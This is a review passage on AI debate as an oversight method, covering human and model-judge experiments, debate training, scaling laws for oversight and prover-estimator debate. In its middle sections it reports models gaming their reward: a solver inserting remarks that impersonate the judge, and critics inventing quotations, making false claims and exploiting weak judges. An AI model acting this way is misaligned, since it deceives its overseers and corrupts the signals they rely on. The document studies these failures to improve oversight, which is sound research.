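Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. In two studies from 2022, Alicia Parrish and others found that short debates didn't help people answer them. A year later, Julian Michael and others found that debate did help on the same questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists the reasons Michael's group gave for the difference: their debates went on until the judge ended them, judges could ask questions, and judges couldn't read the text at all.

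That last change makes the result harder to interpret, because a debater can help just by quoting the story to a judge who can't read it. Akbir Khan and others got gains in 2024 with model judges who also couldn't see the text. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so some of it probably came from retrieving evidence. Zachary Kenton and others, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tried maths, code and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and found smaller gains over consultancy.

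The experiments with hidden texts are still relevant to annotators. An annotator with ten minutes to read a 300-page trial report is in much the same position as a judge who can't see the story, and a well-chosen quotation would help her. But if she reads that the researchers ran twenty tests and doesn't know why that matters, a quotation won't help.

### People who start with the wrong answer

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten technical subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. A judge chose the statement she believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and neither had a text hidden from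 the judge. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the subject.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved people's answers, while consultancy only made them more confident. But the debate group started at 41% correct and the consultancy group near 50%, so only the debate group could have improved by guessing. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If the debates had only made everyone doubt themselves and guess, the group would still have risen to about 50%. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because with 92 people a score of 57.6% is compatible with a true rate between roughly 47% and 67%.

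The weighted vote is better evidence that the debates conveyed information. It also fits the pattern that combining judgments helps when people make different mistakes. Discussing the question in groups after reading the debate didn't improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

People were also right more often when they were more confident. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61% of all judgments were correct, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75% confidence. A developer could therefore train only on the confident judgments, though this would probably discard many of the hardest cases.

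AI models gained much less from judging the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Three other leading models changed by about three points or less. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so the debates led it to change many correct answers to wrong ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The leading models' training probably covered most of these facts already, so the debates added little.

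To get around this, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or false belief about the subject, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. When told to start from the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. They acknowledge that the two instructions may have conflicted, in which case the results partly measure which one a model followed.

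Enlarging a panel of model judges from three to seven didn't significantly improve its decisions when all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, as one would expect if the judges shared errors. During discussion in panels of three, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong answer only 18% of the time. In panels of seven that mixed different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, but those judges also had different simulated personalities, so the choice of models may not explain the whole gain.

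### When a critic helps a weaker model

Elasky and colleagues investigated why debate helps some model judges and not others, using programming problems and abstract visual puzzles. A stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it. In the debate condition, another copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. The judge, a weaker model, could see the full problem and the proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct.

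They scored judges by averaging two measures, one for recognising correct answers and one for recognising wrong ones. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had checked the answer for itself.

| Stronger model, judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
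| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this. Those judges also checked less after the critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its opinion as evidence.

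Elasky and colleagues call this a hypothesis because it comes from only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two. The size of the gains is also uncertain, since the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the judge was given a simpler prompt. But extra computation doesn't fully explain the result, at least for code, because adding a second consultant didn't close the gap.

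Debate mostly helped judges recognize wrong answers, which is useful for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat the mistake. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94–99% of cases. One independent critique was enough, so these results look much like the earlier ones with model critics that had no opponent.

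In those same pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within about three points of it, mostly by relying on its ability to spot errors. Relying on a critic works well when it has no reason to mislead. These critics had none, because Elasky and colleagues did no training and let each critic take whichever side it believed.

### Training models to win

Training changes those incentives, because a model rewarded by a judge will learn whatever persuades the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured how much a critic helps during such training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The two were about equally good at the problems at first, but the model in training soon became better than the judge.

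In the debate version, the same model played both solver and critic. The judge read a solution and a critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The correct answers were not used to calculate these rewards. In the comparison version, the judge read only the solution.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
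|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers, but this was only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues give more weight to what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert remarks in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks and its accuracy held steady. Developers who have no correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy at its peak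 is more useful to them than the two-point gain suggests.

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, saw the same pattern without any training. For each of ten programming problems, they generated up to 20 answers and kept the one that did best with the judge. The selected answers won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, and selecting the critiques the same way brought little further gain.

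The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment was less honest than the solver. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for persuading the judge that solutions were wrong, and it followed the reward. It learned to point out steps that the solver had really skipped, but also to object to supposed ambiguities in the question. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote at such length that the judge sided with it on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which left less room to explain a subtle error. They think that models trained by debate will probably exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

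*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes how Lennie Wells and others trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with an 8-billion-parameter judge. The solver's accuracy rose by more than it did in consultancy. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution in the first and condemn it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver still improved, perhaps because the judge, though it rejected most solutions, was more likely to accept a correct one than a wrong one.

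So debate can improve the solver even when the debates are bad. That may be acceptable for a developer who wants better maths solutions and will never show anyone the critiques, but it's much less acceptable for a reward model, because critiques are a large part of its output.

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply offset much of this harm. Training with the weakened judge and a reply reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no reply. Rebuttals did not help in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where the critic had not been trained to win, so their value may depend on how hard the critic tries to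 mislead the judge.

Another test by Kenton and colleagues had a more discouraging result. The critic learned only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. It learned well when they rewarded it for classifying solutions itself. The critic could therefore identify the correct solutions, but had trouble leading a weaker model to the same verdict.

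### As the gap in ability grows

The judges in most of these experiments were only somewhat weaker than the models they judged. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated what happens when the gap is larger. They measured general ability by Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven. They had many pairs of models play four games in which one model tries to defeat the other's oversight, and fitted lines to the results.

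"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" predicts that when the overseer is 400 Elo points weaker than the model it oversees, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other games, which include finding a hidden flaw in code. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a judge who tosses a coin picks the right side of a debate half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The debate judge is therefore predicted to do barely better than chance at this gap, and the predicted rate gets closer to 50% as the gap grows.

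The judge's ability seems to matter more than the debaters'. On questions about common misconceptions, a debater's general ability made little difference to how often it fooled the judge, whereas more capable judges did better. Stronger debaters may therefore not make the task harder for someone who can already judge debates on a subject, but this doesn't help someone who can't follow the subject at all. The exact figures deserve little weight, because they come from extrapolating fitted lines and the debaters were only told to argue a side, not trained to deceive.

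### Arguments too long to check

A judge can settle a debate only if someone can show her where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often make an argument whose fatal error is very hard to find. They called these "obfuscated arguments" and had no solution to them.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because it has worked out the answer another way, but it has to challenge a particular step. It picks the false one 1% of the time. Otherwise, the judge examines a correct step and the dishonest debater wins.

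One remedy is to require debaters to write out every step in a form that a person can check, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument that is short for an AI system may then become far too long to produce. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that in the software example, debaters would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proposes a different form of debate. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, rather than having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

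In the example with 100 steps, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true. It then expects about one false step, which is enough to doubt the conclusion. To win, the prover has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong, but it can't, because it doesn't know where the error is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover.

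The procedure can reject an honest prover's correct argument. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all true, and its conclusion needs every one of them. If the estimator gives each step 99% and treats the doubts as independent, the chance that all the steps hold is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the procedure rejects the argument. An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that the conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. A program with many overlapping tests supports such an argument, since doubts about any single test matter little. The subgroup objection should also be safe, because it needs only a few steps.

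Stability was hard to define correctly, and the definition caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. Three of the authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

Whether models can learn to debate in this way is an open question. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about long texts. The estimator's probabilities did not steadily improve, and the prover hardly changed. In one transcript, the prover broke a claim into parts that had little to do with it, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%. Guan and Hou see a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, but they don't regard this as a refutation of the theory. The result is only weak evidence about obfuscated arguments in particular, because the models failed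 to learn even when nobody was trying to hide an error.

### Whose standards decide the winner?

In debate, the model is no longer trained on the annotator's list of reasons. A model that points out the subgroup error is not penalized just because she missed it, and it is rewarded if she accepts the point. But she still picks the winner using her own idea of a good argument. If she believes that any result below the 5% threshold must be real, a debater can win by citing the threshold, and training will reinforce that tactic.

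The proofs for prover–estimator debate don't cover this case because they assume that human judgment is correct on the small questions where a debate ends. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which Konstantinos Voudouris and others found that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. An annotator's misconceptions can therefore enter training under both methods, either through the rationales she writes or through the beliefs she relies on when judging a debate.

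Debate also rewards arguments that wrongly persuade the judge, which can't happen when she writes her reasons first. It should therefore help most when she can settle a dispute by looking something up, such as a dose or a published plan. In disputes about tone or style, there may be nothing to look up. Kenton and colleagues say judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones in such areas. All of their results come from maths.

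No study appears to have compared debate with rationale supervision directly. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues come closest. They measured how much a model gains by arguing for the truth. Their score is the probability the judge gives the true answer when a model argues for it, minus the probability the judge gives the false answer when a model argues for that. The table converts their scores to percentage points.

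| What the model's reward depends on | Advantage of the true answer |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the verdict the judge reached alone | 62 points |
| The judge's opinion after one argument | 61 points |
| The judge's opinion after consultancy | 14–18 points |
| The judge's opinion after debate | 68–71 points |

The first row shows a simple form of imitation, and debate did several points better. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used only 100 school maths problems and one judge, GPT-4o mini, and they describe the experiment as a demonstration. The judge gave only verdicts, so the comparison is closer to outcome supervision and can't show how well matching the judge's reasons would have worked.

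Debate and rewarding human-like reasons might work better together. Debate helped Elasky and colleagues' judges only when they checked the critic's claims, and rewarding human-like reasons seems to teach model judges to check. A reward model trained on annotators' reasons might therefore judge debates well, with stronger models supplying the points that the annotators missed. But it might also have learned what annotators usually object to, and dismiss the subgroup error because no annotator had mentioned one.
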